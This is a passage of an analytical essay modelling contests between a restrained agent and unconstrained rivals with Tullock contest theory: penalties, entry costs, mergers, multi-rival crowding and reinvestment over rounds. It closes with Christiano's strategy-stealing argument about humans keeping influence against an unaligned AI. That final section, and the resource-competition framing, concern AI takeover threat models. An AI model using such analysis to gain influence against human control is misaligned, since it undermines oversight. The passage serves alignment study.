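In the bottom row of each table, where κ is 9, R spends about 1 and U about 9, but R's share is 10 percent in one table and 25 percent in the other. Even someone who knew exactly what both sides spent couldn't tell how much restraint reduced R's share without also knowing how decisive the competition was.

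U's spending also falls less, by a quarter between the top and bottom rows, compared with almost two thirds when r was 1. U's total spending is rV·s·(1 − s), so for a given prize and decisiveness it depends only on how evenly the sides divide the prize, and that division stays more even at r = 0.5.

A contest can have these shares even if chances of winning are proportional to effort. *Two-Stage Asymmetric Tullock Contests with Cost Shifters and Endogenous Continuation Decision* (Reichel, 2025) models a triathlon in which athletes who swim in another's wake have lower costs on the bike and the run. Cost rises with the square of effort, so the odds of winning are proportional to the square root of the cost ratio. An athlete with half the cost of an otherwise identical rival wins 58.6 percent of the time, which is U's share in the second row. If R's penalty also rises with the square of its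 effort, the amounts spent match the table as well.

One of Reichel's propositions about the rival's response, however, conflicts with the paper's own formula for two players. The proposition states that when a player's cost falls, the other players' efforts fall or stay the same. Applied to a penalty, this would mean that U never reduces its effort when R's cost rises. But under the formula, if the player whose cost falls is the underdog, the rival's effort rises until the contest is even, as Baik and Nti found. When R is level or behind, the tables therefore match the formula rather than the proposition.

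### The prize and what is left of it

R's share describes how the sides divide the prize, but it doesn't account for what they spend fighting over it. Häfner and Nöldeke (2016) contrast bargaining, where the two parties' shares can add up to the whole value, with contests, where payoffs add up to less because spending uses up the rest. At a κ of 2 in the first table, R's payoff is 22 percent of the prize and U's is 44 percent, and the two sides spend the remaining third on their efforts.

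How much R ends up with relative to U depends on whether R's handicap is a penalty or a real cost, and on what each side owned before the contest. The next table returns to r = 1 and a prize of 100. The third column assumes that R's true cost is 1 and the rest of its handicap is a penalty. The fourth assumes that the whole handicap is a real cost. The last column makes the same assumption as the third, but also gives each side 100 units of other resources that are not at stake.

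| Cost ratio κ | R's share of the prize | R's share of what is left, penalty | R's share of what is left, real cost | R's share of all resources, penalty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 33.3% | 33.3% | 20% | 45.8% |
| 4 | 20% | 20% | 5.9% | 41.4% |
| 9 | 10% | 10% | 1.2% | 37.6% |

With a penalty, R's share of what is left of the prize after both sides' spending equals its share of the prize. This also depends on setting r to 1 and on equal true costs; at r = 0.5 and a κ of 9, R wins 25 percent of the prize but has 26.7 percent of what is left. R does much worse when the higher cost is real, because it spends as much as U and wins far less. With r back at 1, a κ of 9 and a prize of 100, R wins 10, spends 9 and keeps 1, while U keeps 81. Under a penalty of the same size, R keeps 9, nine times as much.

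In the last column, an R that wins only a tenth of the prize still ends up with more than a third of all resources, because most of what it owns was never in the contest. If the prize were 1,000 instead of 100 and each side still owned 100 outside it, the same κ of 9 would leave R with 190 and U with 910, or about 17 percent for R. Whether a penalty threatens R's overall position therefore depends on both κ and the size of the contested resources relative to everything else.

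In all of these figures, as in Tullock's model, effort is gone once a side has spent it. Some real spending leaves a usable asset, such as a data centre that a company built to win a contract and can use afterwards. If both sides recover half of their spending at a κ of 4, U's material payoff rises from 64 to 72 and R's from 16 to 18. U gains more, but R's share of the combined payoff stays at 20 percent. R's share is also unchanged at every other κ in the penalty column, because U's spending and material payoff are both κ times R's.

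## How large can the penalty be before the restrained side nears zero?

When both sides choose their efforts simultaneously and can enter the contest for free, no finite cost ratio κ reduces R's share of the prize to zero. The share can become very small, though, and how fast it falls depends on the decisiveness r. It reaches a tenth at a κ of 81 when r is 0.5, 9 when r is 1, and 5 in an all-pay auction. When r is above 1 and κ is large, R sometimes makes no effort.

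### When R always takes part

If r is at most 1, R's share is 1/(1 + κ^r) at every κ. At r = 1, a κ of 99 leaves R with 1 percent and a κ of 999 leaves it with 0.1 percent. R keeps competing because U cuts its effort, as in the earlier example with a κ of 4, and the same happens at every κ. Suppose that r is 1 and each unit of effort costs U 1. R's first small unit of effort raises its winnings at the rate V/y, and U's equilibrium effort y is Vκ/(1 + κ)², so

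V / y = (1 + κ)² / κ = κ + 2 + 1/κ

R's marginal cost of effort, including the penalty, is only κ, so the first unit is always worthwhile. When r is below 1, the first units are worth even more, because the marginal gain in R's share grows without bound as its effort approaches zero.

This result applies to a prize decided by a single contest. *Generalized Multidimensional Contests with Asymmetric Players* also covers rivals who fight several contests at once, with the prize going to whoever wins the majority. To guarantee a pure equilibrium at every cost ratio, r must be at most 1/2 for three contests and at most 1/3 for five. Suppose R and U compete for three licences at r = 1, and whoever gets at least two controls the market. With the paper's formulas, R's costs exceed its expected prize once κ is above about 1.55, so R would rather withdraw. At that point it still has a 34 percent chance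 of controlling the market. Someone who analysed each licence separately would conclude that R never drops out.

### When R starts to stay out

When r is above 1, a very small effort gives R a score below zero, because the first units of effort add almost nothing to R's share but cost as much as later ones. As effort increases further, the score may rise to a peak before falling again. R should choose the effort at the peak if its score there is above zero, and otherwise make no effort.

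In the pure equilibrium, R's total cost including the penalty is rV·s·(1 − s), so its score is

V·s − rV·s·(1 − s) = V·s·[1 − r(1 − s)]

The score is at least zero only if U's share, 1 − s, is no more than 1/r. Replacing s with 1/(1 + κ^r) turns this into

r ≤ 1 + κ^(−r)

For r between 1 and 2, the largest cost ratio that satisfies the condition is

κ* = (r − 1)^(−1/r)

*Payoff Shares in Two-Player Contests* (Häfner and Nöldeke, 2016) proves that an equivalent condition is necessary and sufficient for a pure equilibrium when players' efforts count for different amounts. Sufficiency is harder to prove. When r is above 1, a player's gain from an extra unit of effort first rises and then falls, so an effort where the extra gain equals the extra cost is the player's best choice if it does at least as well as no effort. *Optimal Accuracy of Unbiased Tullock Contests with Two Heterogeneous Players*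 (Sahm, 2022) gives the same threshold for players who value the prize differently.

For r = 1.5, κ* is 1.59, which is an effort penalty of only 0.59 if both true costs are 1. With a prize of 100, R then puts in 21 units of effort and U puts in 33.3. R wins a third of the prize, but its score is zero. In general, R's share at the threshold is (r − 1)/r.

| Decisiveness | Largest κ at which R always competes | R's share at that κ |
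| --- | --- | --- |
| r = 1 or less | No limit | – |
| r = 1.1 | 8.1 | 9.1% |
| r = 1.2 | 3.8 | 16.7% |
| r = 1.5 | 1.59 | 33.3% |
| r = 1.8 | 1.13 | 44.4% |
| r = 2 or more | 1 | 50% |

Suppose r is 1.5 and κ is 3, well above the threshold. Under the formulas for the pure equilibrium, R would put in 6.8 units of effort and U 20.3. R would win 16.1, but its costs including the penalty would be 20.3, so it would do better by making no effort. But R can't stay out with certainty either. If it did, U would cut its effort to almost nothing, and R would want to compete again.

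In the actual equilibrium, U always puts in 17.6 units. R puts in 11.1 units with probability 53 percent and nothing otherwise. When R competes, it wins a third of the prize. That third is worth 33.3, which equals the cost of 11.1 units at 3 each, so R is indifferent between competing and staying out.

The probability that R takes part has a simple formula. R can be indifferent only if its score from competing is zero, so whenever it competes it must win the same share as at the threshold, (r − 1)/r. The total cost of its effort is then also the same as at the threshold. Since each unit costs R more than it did there, its effort is smaller by the factor κ*/κ. U's effort is smaller by the same factor, because R's share depends on the ratio of the two efforts. But extra effort helps U only when R competes. For U to want to spend κ*/κ of what it spent at the threshold, R has to compete with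 probability κ*/κ. R's expected share is therefore

(κ*/κ)·(r − 1)/r

With an r of 1.5 and a κ of 3, this is 17.6 percent.

Wang (2010), in *The Optimal Accuracy Level in Asymmetric Contests*, constructed equilibria for contestants of unequal ability. Sahm credits Wang with the equilibrium for this middle range, in which one side randomizes and the other doesn't. Ewerhart (2017), in *Revenue ranking of optimally biased contests*, proves that there is only one equilibrium for r up to 2, so within that range these figures aren't made less useful by another equilibrium in which R does better. Feng and Lu (2017) address the same question in *Uniqueness of equilibrium in two-player asymmetric Tullock contests with intermediate discriminatory power*.

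### Very decisive contests

In a two-sided all-pay auction, the side with the lower valuation makes no effort with a probability equal to the difference between the two valuations divided by the higher one. *The all-pay auction with complete information* (Baye, Kovenock and de Vries, 1996) credits this result to Hillman and Riley. When the two sides are otherwise equal, R's penalty in effect divides its valuation by κ, so R makes no effort with probability 1 − 1/κ.

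Suppose the prize is 100 and κ is 2, so each unit of effort costs U 1 and R 2. U draws its effort uniformly at random between 0 and 50. R makes no effort half the time and otherwise draws from the same range. An effort of x by R beats U's with probability x/50, so it wins 2x on average and costs 2x. R's average payoff is therefore zero at every effort in the range. An effort of y by U wins with probability 0.5 + y/100, so U's average payoff is 50 + y − y = 50 at every effort in the range. Neither side can gain by changing its strategy. R takes part half the time and wins half of those contests, so its overall probability of winning is 1/(2κ), or 25 percent here.

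Hillman and Riley (1989), in *Politically Contestable Rents and Transfers*, conclude that unequal valuations discourage low-valuation contenders from taking part. They use this to explain why few groups compete for political favours and why those groups spend little compared with what the favours are worth. The expressions for expected spending in Kirkegaard (2010), *Incomplete Information and Rent Dissipation in Deterministic Contests*, lead to the same conclusion for a penalised R. If both true costs are 1, U spends V/(2κ) on average and R spends V/(2κ²). At a κ of 10, the two together spend only 5.5 percent of the prize's value, which an observer might mistake for a lack of interest in the prize.

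For a finite r above 2, the pure-equilibrium formula for R's share is badly wrong. At r = 10 and κ = 2, it gives about 0.1 percent, but R's correct share is 25 percent, the same as in the all-pay auction. *Rent seeking and rent dissipation* (Alcalde and Dahm, 2010) proved that a mixed equilibrium exists for a wide class of contests, including those between rivals with different valuations. According to *Mixed equilibria in Tullock contests* (Ewerhart, 2014), many of these contests have an equilibrium that matches the all-pay auction in each side's probability of taking part, average spending, probability of winning and expected payoff.

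The efforts themselves are quite different. Ewerhart shows that when two identical sides compete at a finite r above 2, they choose only from separate levels of effort. With a prize of 100 and r = 3, each side puts in 60.1 with probability 79 percent, 14.4 with probability 14 percent, 4.7 with probability 4 percent, and smaller amounts the rest of the time. An effort of 30 would be too small to compete with 60.1 and needlessly large against 14.4.

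Alcalde and Dahm's result did not rule out other equilibria in which R does better or worse. Ewerhart (2017), in *Contests with small noise and the robustness of the all-pay auction*, gives conditions under which every equilibrium has the same payoffs and total spending as the all-pay auction. Sahm states that every equilibrium for r above 2 also has the same probabilities of winning. Ewerhart (2024), in *On the uniqueness of the mixed equilibrium in the Tullock contest*, proves that the two-player contest has exactly one equilibrium in randomized strategies. R's share is therefore 1/(2κ) whenever r is 2 or more.

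All of this assumes that each side knows how much the other values the prize. Kirkegaard studies an all-pay auction in which each side knows only its own valuation, and finds that both sides then always make some effort, unless they value the prize at nothing. Suppose U's valuation is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, and R's, after the penalty, anything from 0 to 100/κ. Kirkegaard's equations then give R a 1/(1 + κ) probability of winning, the same as at r = 1 with known valuations. At a κ of 9, this is 10 percent, compared with 5.6 percent in an all-pay auction with known valuations. Private information therefore keeps R in the contest, but in this example it less than doubles R's probability of winning, however large κ is.

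### How much penalty leaves how much share

The formulas can be turned round to give the largest κ that leaves R with a chosen share.

| Decisiveness | R keeps 25% | R keeps 10% | R keeps 5% | R keeps 1% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| r = 0.5 | 9 | 81 | 361 | 9,801 |
| r = 1 | 3 | 9 | 19 | 99 |
| r = 1.5 | 2.1 | 5.3 | 10.6 | 52.9 |
| All-pay auction, or r of 2 or more | 2 | 5 | 10 | 50 |

Decisiveness (r) matters much more below 1 than above it. The κ that leaves R with 5 percent falls from 361 at r = 0.5 to 19 at r = 1, but only to 10 in the all-pay auction. When r is below 1 and κ is large, R's share is roughly 1/κ^r, so each change in r has a large effect. R's share is roughly 1/κ at r = 1 and half that in the all-pay auction. Contests between these two cases give R a share between those two values because, as Sahm notes, the stronger side's probability of winning rises steadily with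 r up to 2 and then stays constant.

Designers who don't know r should therefore worry most about whether it is below 1. If they choose a κ of 81 because they believe r is 0.5, they expect R to keep 10 percent of the prize. But R keeps 1.2 percent if r is really 1, and 0.6 percent in an all-pay auction. If they choose a κ of 9 because they believe r is 1, R keeps 10 percent if they are right and 5.6 percent in the worst case, an all-pay auction.

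The next table converts the r = 1 row into penalty rates, for a prize of 100 and true costs of 1 on both sides.

| R's share | Cost ratio κ | λ per unit of effort | λ on the share R wins |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 25% | 3 | 2 | 66.7 |
| 10% | 9 | 8 | 88.9 |
| 5% | 19 | 18 | 94.7 |
| 1% | 99 | 98 | 99.0 |

Designers have to roughly double the effort penalty to halve a small share, so small errors in λ don't matter much. If R's true cost were 2 instead of 1, every effort penalty in the table would be 1 lower, because R's higher true cost would already account for part of κ.

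Share penalties need to be set much more precisely. With a prize of 100 and r = 1, raising λ from 88.9 to 94.7 halves R's share, and raising it by about 4 more cuts the share to a fifth of that. In an all-pay auction with the same prize, R's share is (V − λ)/(2V), so each extra point of λ lowers it by half a percentage point until it reaches zero.

### Ways to reach exactly zero

A penalty on the share R wins stops R from competing once λ reaches V, however decisive the contest is. Designers can cross this threshold by accident if they overestimate the prize. Suppose r is 1 and they set λ at 90 for a prize they believe is worth 100. If they are right, R keeps 9.1 percent. If the prize is really worth 95, R keeps 5 percent, and if it is worth 90, R keeps nothing. With this penalty, R would also ignore every contest for a prize worth less than 90.

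A fixed cost of taking part can also keep R out completely. Suppose R must pay F before it can compete, for example to prepare a bid, and U can see whether R has entered before the sides choose their efforts. At r = 1, R's total cost of effort including the penalty is V·s·(1 − s), so before paying F its score is V·s², or

V / (1 + κ)²

R stays out once its expected payoff before the entry cost F is less than F. If the prize V is 100 and F is 4, R stays out when κ passes 4, or when an effort penalty passes 3 if both true costs are 1. At that threshold, R's share of the prize drops from about 20 percent to zero. R never competes for a share smaller than √(F/V), so an entry cost of 1 percent of the prize rules out shares below 10 percent, and one of 0.01 percent rules out shares below 1 percent.

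R leaves the contest long before competing would lose it money. At a κ of 4, it wins 20, spends 4 on effort and pays 4 to enter, so it ends up with 12 more than if it had stayed out. Its winnings would cover its real spending and the entry cost up to a κ of about 23, so between 4 and 23 R stays out only because of the penalty.

The same entry cost drives R out at a smaller penalty when the contest is more decisive. At r = 0.5, R stays until κ is about 155, when its share is 7.4 percent. At r = 1.5, it leaves at a κ of only 1.31, when its share is still 40 percent. In an all-pay auction, R's score is zero at any κ above 1, so it can't cover any entry cost. If the two sides have equal true costs, any penalty combined with any entry cost keeps R out. The tolerance table's all-pay auction figures therefore apply only when entry is free or when U can't see whether R has entered.

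If U can't see whether R has entered, R cannot stay out for certain, because U would then cut its effort and make entry worthwhile again. At r = 1, with a prize of 100 and an entry cost F of 4, R enters with probability 4/κ once κ is above 4, and wins a fifth of the prize when it enters. At κ = 8, R's expected share is 10 percent, compared with zero if U can see that R has stayed out. Without an entry cost it would be 11.1 percent, so most of the entry cost's effect on R's share depends on U knowing that R has stayed out.

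U can also drive R out by moving first. Suppose r is 1, entry is free, and U commits itself to an effort that R can see, perhaps by building a data centre. U can now choose its effort with R's reply in mind. If U's cost is 1, its best choice is Vκ/4 for κ between 1 and 2, and R's share is

s = 1 − κ/2

When U moves first, R's share of the prize is 25 percent at a κ of 1.5, 10 percent at 1.8, and zero at 2. With a κ of 2 and a prize of 100, U commits 50 units of effort. R's first unit of effort would then raise its winnings at a rate of 100/50 = 2, which only equals its marginal cost, so R makes no effort. U nets 50, compared with 44.4 when the sides move simultaneously. At a higher κ, U can keep R out with less effort, since V/κ is enough. If both true costs are 1, an effort penalty of 1 leaves R with nothing when U moves first, but with a third of the prize when the sides move simultaneously.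 The order of moves can affect R's share more than the decisiveness of the contest does.

### Choosing a minimum viable share

When R's share shrinks smoothly, the model doesn't define a point where it becomes "near zero". Someone has to choose a minimum viable share, the smallest that would still be useful, and this depends on what R is for. Suppose R's owners want it to be able to block decisions that require more than two thirds of the votes, and votes are proportional to resources. R then needs a third of the prize, so κ can be at most 4 when r is 0.5, 2 when r is 1, 1.59 when r is 1.5, and 1.5 in an all-pay auction. If R only needs 5 percent to keep a research programme running, κ can go up to the much higher limits in the tolerance table.

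R can also go long periods without winning anything, which its average share doesn't show. In an all-pay auction with a κ of 10, R stays out of nine contests in ten and wins half of the others, for a 5 percent share. Over 20 separate contests, it would win one on average but have a 36 percent chance of winning none.

Even when the sides can divide the prize, R may never receive its average share in any single contest. At r = 1.5 and κ = 3, R averages 17.6 percent of the prize, but in each contest it gets either a third or nothing. A minimum share for R should therefore specify how often R must receive it. If R's owners require at least 5 percent of the prize in nine contests out of ten, the largest κ they can accept at r = 1.5 is 1.76, compared with 10.6 if they require only an average of 5 percent.

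## What changes with more than two competitors?

With one unconstrained rival and r = 1, R stays in the contest at any finite κ, because U cuts its effort as R weakens. With two unconstrained rivals, R drops out when κ reaches 2. The two rivals compete with each other even when R does nothing, so their combined effort stays too high for R's first unit of effort to be worthwhile. With ten unconstrained rivals, R drops out when κ reaches 1.11.

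### How crowding decides who takes part

Suppose that r is 1, and let α again be the total effort of all the players. If a player values the prize at v, pays c per unit of effort and holds a share s, one more small unit raises its winnings at the rate v(1 − s)/α. A player that takes part adds effort until this equals c, so its share is

s = 1 − (c/v)·α

or zero if that is negative. Every player faces the same α, and Díaz-García and colleagues prove that only one value of α makes all the shares add up to 1. Their lemma also lists v − cα as each player's payoff, but that is v·s, what the player wins before paying for its effort. After that cost, the player has v·s² left.

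Cornes and Hartley (2001), in *Asymmetric Contests with General Technologies*, reach the same equilibrium with what they call share functions. On a graph of share against total effort, each player's line starts at 1, slopes down to zero at v/c and stays there. The equilibrium is the point where the players' shares add up to 1. The sum falls as long as it is positive, so only one such point exists.

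The common number α measures how crowded the contest is, because a newcomer's first small unit of effort raises its winnings at the rate v/α. A newcomer whose marginal cost is higher than this rate stays out. When two players with marginal costs of 1 compete for a prize of 100, α is 50 and the rate is 2. With ten such players, α is 90 and the rate is only 1.11.

*Asymmetric Rent-Seeking with More than Two Contestants* (Stein, 2002) solved the contest for players who differ in their valuations or abilities. *Effort Maximization in Asymmetric N-Person Contest Games* (Franke, Kanzow and colleagues, 2009) restates Stein's rule for who takes part. When all players value the prize equally, the rule amounts to ranking them by cost and letting them in one at a time, starting with the lowest. The first two always take part. Each later player joins only if its cost is less than the sum of the costs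 of those already in, divided by one less than their number.

In an example from Franke and colleagues, three players have costs of 2, 3 and 3.5. A fourth takes part if its cost is 4 but not if it is 4.5, and the threshold under the rule is 8.5/2 = 4.25. If R were the fourth player, with a true cost of 3.5, it would win 12.5 percent of the prize with no penalty, 4 percent with an effort penalty of 0.5, and nothing once the penalty reached 0.75.

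### One restrained agent against several unconstrained rivals

Now suppose that R faces m unconstrained rivals, each with a cost of 1, and that everyone values the prize at V. The shares add up to 1 when

m(1 − α/V) + (1 − κα/V) = 1

This gives α = Vm/(m + κ), and R's share is

s = (m + κ − κm) / (m + κ)

With one rival, this is the familiar 1/(1 + κ). With two or more, it reaches zero at

κ = m / (m − 1)

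| Unconstrained rivals | R's share, κ = 1 | κ = 1.1 | κ = 1.25 | κ = 1.5 | κ = 2 | R drops out at |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 50% | 47.6% | 44.4% | 40% | 33.3% | Never |
| 2 | 33.3% | 29.0% | 23.1% | 14.3% | 0 | κ = 2 |
| 3 | 25% | 19.5% | 11.8% | 0 | 0 | κ = 1.5 |
| 5 | 16.7% | 9.8% | 0 | 0 | 0 | κ = 1.25 |
| 10 | 9.1% | 0.9% | 0 | 0 | 0 | κ = 1.11 |

R's share falls down each column partly because more players divide the prize, which would happen without any penalty, and partly because of the penalty itself. At a κ of 1.1, the penalty reduces R's share by about a twentieth when it has one rival and by nine tenths when it has ten.

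If R's true cost is also 1, it drops out at an effort penalty of 1/(m − 1) or a share penalty of V/m. For a prize of 100, a share penalty of 50 is enough with two rivals, and 10 is enough with ten. Designers who test a penalty against a single competitor could therefore choose one that looks harmless but makes R drop out when there are more competitors.

When R drops out, it loses less in net resources than in share of the prize. Against ten rivals for a prize of 100, an R with no penalty wins 9.1 but spends 8.3 on effort, so it keeps only 0.8. Against two rivals, it wins 33.3 and keeps 11.1. At a κ of 2, R drops out against two rivals and gives up that 11.1, although its first unit of effort would still win 2 and use 1 in resources.

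Matros (2006), in *Rent-seeking with asymmetric valuations: Addition or deletion of a player*, finds that an extra player lowers every existing player's chance of winning and raises the fraction of the prize's value that the players spend in total, but that an individual player may spend more or less than before. For example, if κ is 4 and a second unconstrained rival joins the contest, R's effort falls from 4 to zero. The first rival's effort rises from 16 to 25, even though its share falls from 80 to 50 percent, because its new opponent is also unconstrained.

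### Several restrained agents

The restrained agents may also be the more numerous. If n of them face one unconstrained rival, their combined share is

n / (nκ + 1)

This rises from 1/(1 + κ) towards 1/κ as n grows. If they face m unconstrained rivals, the same calculation gives

n(m + κ − κm) / (m + nκ)

| Restrained agents | One rival, κ = 1.5 | One rival, κ = 2 | One rival, κ = 4 | Two rivals, κ = 1.5 | Two rivals, κ = 2 |
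| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 40% | 33.3% | 20% | 14.3% | 0 |
| 2 | 50% | 40% | 22.2% | 20% | 0 |
| 4 | 57.1% | 44.4% | 23.5% | 25% | 0 |
| 10 | 62.5% | 47.6% | 24.4% | 29.4% | 0 |
| Limit as n grows | 66.7% | 50% | 25% | 33.3% | 0 |

Adding restrained agents raises their combined share less when the penalty is large. When κ is 2, going from one restrained agent to four raises that share from 33 to 44 percent, but when κ is 4, the same change adds only 3.5 percentage points. Each new agent pushes total effort closer to V/κ, the level at which restrained agents start to drop out. Even at that level, a single unconstrained rival holds 1 − 1/κ of the prize, so when κ is 2, no number of restrained agents can push its share below half.

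Against two or more unconstrained rivals, the point at which restrained agents drop out doesn't depend on their number, n. In the last formula, n multiplies the bracket m + κ − κm but does not appear inside it, so it can't change when the bracket reaches zero. At that point the restrained agents make no effort, and total effort is only what the unconstrained rivals exert against one another, V(m − 1)/m. Cornes and Hartley prove more generally that once there are enough of the most efficient players, only they compete, however many weaker players there are. With a κ of 1.5, restrained agents make no effort against three or more unconstrained rivals.

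A single unconstrained rival can't keep the restrained agents out in this way, so the number of unconstrained rivals can matter more than the number of restrained agents. Four restrained agents with a κ of 1.5 together hold 57 percent of the prize against one unconstrained rival, 25 percent against two, and nothing against three.

### When effort counts for less or more

These thresholds are for r = 1. Fu and Wu (2018), in *On the Optimal Design of Lottery Contests*, explain that contests between several unequal players generally have no explicit solution when r is below 1. However, the case of one R against identical rivals can be solved at r = 0.5. With a κ of 2, R gets 23.6 percent of the prize against two rivals and 5 percent against ten, whereas it would get nothing in either case at r = 1.

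As with one rival, R never drops out when r is below 1, because very small efforts are so productive. Cornes and Hartley doubt that this is realistic. They suggest replacing x^r with (x + k)^r − k^r, with k a positive constant, so that effort still has diminishing returns but the first unit has only a limited effect. R can then drop out even when r is below 1. For example, if k is 1, r is 0.5 and ten rivals compete for a prize of 100, R drops out at a κ of about 3.

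When r is above 1, Cornes and Hartley find that at most r/(r − 1) players can be active in a pure equilibrium, and that there may be several equilibria. Suppose r is 1.5, the prize is 100, and three restrained agents with a κ of 1.2 face one unconstrained rival. In one equilibrium, the restrained agents each put in 27.8 units and share the whole prize, and the rival stays out because any effort would lose it money. In another, the rival competes with only one restrained agent, which wins 43 percent of the prize. The model doesn't determine which equilibrium will occur.

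Under Cornes and Hartley's conditions, one type of player can keep all other types out in this way only if the excluded players are not too much more efficient, although they write that any type, even the least efficient, can do so. In this example, the unconstrained rival would enter if κ were above about 1.31.

In an all-pay auction, two unconstrained rivals are enough to keep R out at any κ above 1. If the prize is 100 and each rival independently picks its effort uniformly at random between 0 and 100, an effort of x by R beats both with probability (x/100)². R's expected winnings are x²/100, which is never more than x, and its cost is κx, so R expects a loss from any positive effort.

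### Pooling effort

Restrained agents might try to overcome a disadvantage by working together. Huck, Konrad and Müller (2000), in *Merger in Contests*, find that merging can be profitable, depending on how decisive the contest is, how many contestants there are and how the merged side competes afterwards. In *Merger and Collusion in Contests*, Konrad, Huck and Müller show that the choice between keeping several entries and combining them into one depends on the curvature of the function that turns effort into chances of winning.

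Suppose four agents each have 5 units of effort and their rival has 20. At r = 1, the four get half the prize in total, whether they enter separately or pool their effort into a single entry. At r = 2, they get 20 percent if they enter separately and 50 percent if they pool their effort. At r = 0.5, they get 67 percent if they enter separately and still get 50 percent if they pool their effort.

These figures hold effort fixed, but a merger also changes how much effort the agents want to make. Take four restrained agents with a κ of 2 and one unconstrained rival, at r = 1 and with a prize of 100. When the four compete separately, each ignores that some of its winnings come from the other three. A merged agent that maximises their combined score accounts for this and makes less effort. Their share falls from 44.4 to 33.3 percent, and what they keep after real spending falls from 24.7 to 22.2,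 but their combined score rises from 4.9 to 11.1 because they incur a smaller penalty. Restrained agents that decide for themselves whether to merge might therefore do so even when it leaves their owners with less.

A merger among restrained agents doesn't move the drop-out point at r = 1 either, unless it also lowers their costs or penalty, because the merged agent has the same κ as its members. A merger among the unconstrained rivals helps R more. Three of them keep out an R with a κ of 1.5, but if they merge into one, R returns and wins 40 percent. The three would still gain slightly from merging, keeping a combined 36 instead of 33.3.

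### Rivals in separate contests

R might also face each rival in a separate two-player contest with its own prize. *Strategic Coalitions in Networked Contest Games* (Díaz-García, Bullo and Marden, 2024) studies networks of such contests at r = 1. When each player can exert as much effort as it wants at a constant cost per unit, its share in one contest doesn't depend on the others. R therefore gets 1/(1 + κ) of each prize, however many rivals it has. With two rivals and κ = 2, R gets a third of each prize, but it would get nothing if all three competed for a single prize.

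The contests become linked when players have fixed budgets. In one of the paper's examples, players 1 and 3 each compete with player 2 but not with each other. Player 1 has a budget of 6 and competes for a prize of 2, while player 3 has a budget of 1 and competes for a prize of 10. Player 2 has a budget of 6 for both contests. If player 1 gives one unit of its budget to player 3, player 3's expected winnings rise from 1.61 to 2.63 and player 1's from 1.77 to 1.86. Player 1 gains because player 2 moves effort to the more valuable contest, cutting what it spends against player 1 from about 0.80 to 0.38. *Inefficient Alliance Formation in Coalitional Blotto Games* (2024) describes the same kind of mutual gain in contests where the larger allocation wins outright.

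Two restrained agents with a common rival could use such a transfer, but only if the rival can't increase its total effort. A fixed budget also changes the penalty's effect. Every player in the network model has to spend its whole budget, so an effort penalty would lower R's score by the same amount however R divided its effort, and wouldn't affect its choices. A penalty on the share R wins could still affect them. The same λ is larger relative to a small prize, so R would move effort towards the larger prizes.

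## Does a small disadvantage grow when winnings are reinvested?

A penalty that slightly reduces R's share in one contest can reduce it to almost nothing over a long series. At r = 1 and a κ of 1.1, R wins 47.6 percent of a single prize against one equal rival. If each side then competes with what it won in the previous round, R's share falls to about 9 percent after 24 rounds and keeps falling towards zero. At r = 0.5, the same penalty never takes R's share below 47.6 percent.

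### A contest in rounds

These figures come from an extension of the Tullock algebra, not from a published paper. In every round, R and U compete for a new divisible prize of the same value. A side's resources at the start of a round multiply its effort, so a side with twice the resources gets twice as much effective effort from each unit of spending. A side's winnings then replace its previous resources for the next round. Each side considers only the current round when it chooses its effort.

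Write ρ for the ratio of R's resources to U's. R's odds in a round are then (ρx/y)^r. As in a single contest, U puts in κ times as much effort as R, so R's odds are (ρ/κ)^r. Because winnings become resources, this is also the ratio at the start of the next round:

ρ(next) = (ρ/κ)^r

With r = 0.5, κ = 2 and equal starting resources, R wins 41.4 percent in the first round, 37.3 percent in the second and 35.3 percent in the third. The ratio of R's resources to U's settles at 0.5, which gives R a one-third share. R would reach the same share if it started with only a tenth of U's resources, because a less than proportional return to effort favours the side with fewer resources.

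The ratio settles at κ^(−r/(1−r)) for any r below 1. The exponent grows quickly in magnitude as r approaches 1, so small differences in decisiveness greatly change the long-run ratio. The table starts from equal resources.

| Decisiveness | First-round share, κ = 1.1 | Long-run share, κ = 1.1 | Long-run share, κ = 1.5 | Long-run share, κ = 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| r = 0.5 | 48.8% | 47.6% | 40% | 33.3% |
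| r = 0.8 | 48.1% | 40.6% | 16.5% | 5.9% |
| r = 0.9 | 47.9% | 29.8% | 2.5% | 0.2% |
| r = 0.95 | 47.7% | 14.1% | Under 0.1% | Under 0.1% |
| r = 1 | 47.6% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first-round shares at a κ of 1.1 are almost identical, so an observer could learn very little from a single contest about which row applies. Ten rounds would not be enough either. R would then have 33 percent at r = 0.95 and 28 percent at r = 1, although its share is falling toward 14 percent in the first case and toward zero in the second.

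At r = 1, ρ falls by a factor of κ every round, so any penalty that raises κ above 1 drives ρ toward zero. The size of the penalty determines only how long this takes. Starting from equal resources, R falls below 10 percent after 4 rounds when κ is 2, 24 rounds when κ is 1.1, and 221 rounds when κ is 1.01.

When r is above 1, a large enough early lead grows from round to round. At r = 1.5 and κ = 1.1, R gains ground despite its penalty if it starts with more than 57 percent of the resources, and loses ground if it starts with less. Starting from equal resources, it wins 46.4, 41.2 and 33.6 percent in the first three rounds. By the fourth, its smaller resources have raised its effective cost ratio, κ/ρ, to 2.17, and no pure equilibrium exists above 1.59. R now has a 27 percent probability of making no effort, in which case it wins nothing and has no resources for later rounds. The risk is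 about the same in every later round, so R has only about a 10 percent chance of remaining in the contest after ten rounds.

An exponent of 1 is also the dividing line in the model in *Contest Dynamics Between Cooperation and Exploitation* (2025), where contenders don't choose their effort. Two contenders stake everything they have, and the winner takes both stakes. If one has 60 and the other 40, the richer contender ends up with 69 on average when the exponent is 2 and 55 when it is 0.5. The paper calls exponents above 1 "rich-rewarding" and those below 1 "poor-rewarding".

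### The strategy-stealing assumption

The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano has argued that a majority can keep its share of influence against an unaligned AI by copying the AI's strategy. His strategy-stealing assumption is that for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to influence the long-run future, a similarly sized group of humans has an analogous strategy that captures about as much influence. This influence has to be flexible, meaning people can decide later how to use it. Suppose humans control 99 percent of the world's resources and an unaligned AI controls 1 percent. The humans could divide into 99 groups, each with the same resources as the AI and equally effective at gaining influence. By symmetry, each group should end up with as much influence as the AI, which leaves humans with 99 percent. Christiano credits this argument to Jessica Taylor.

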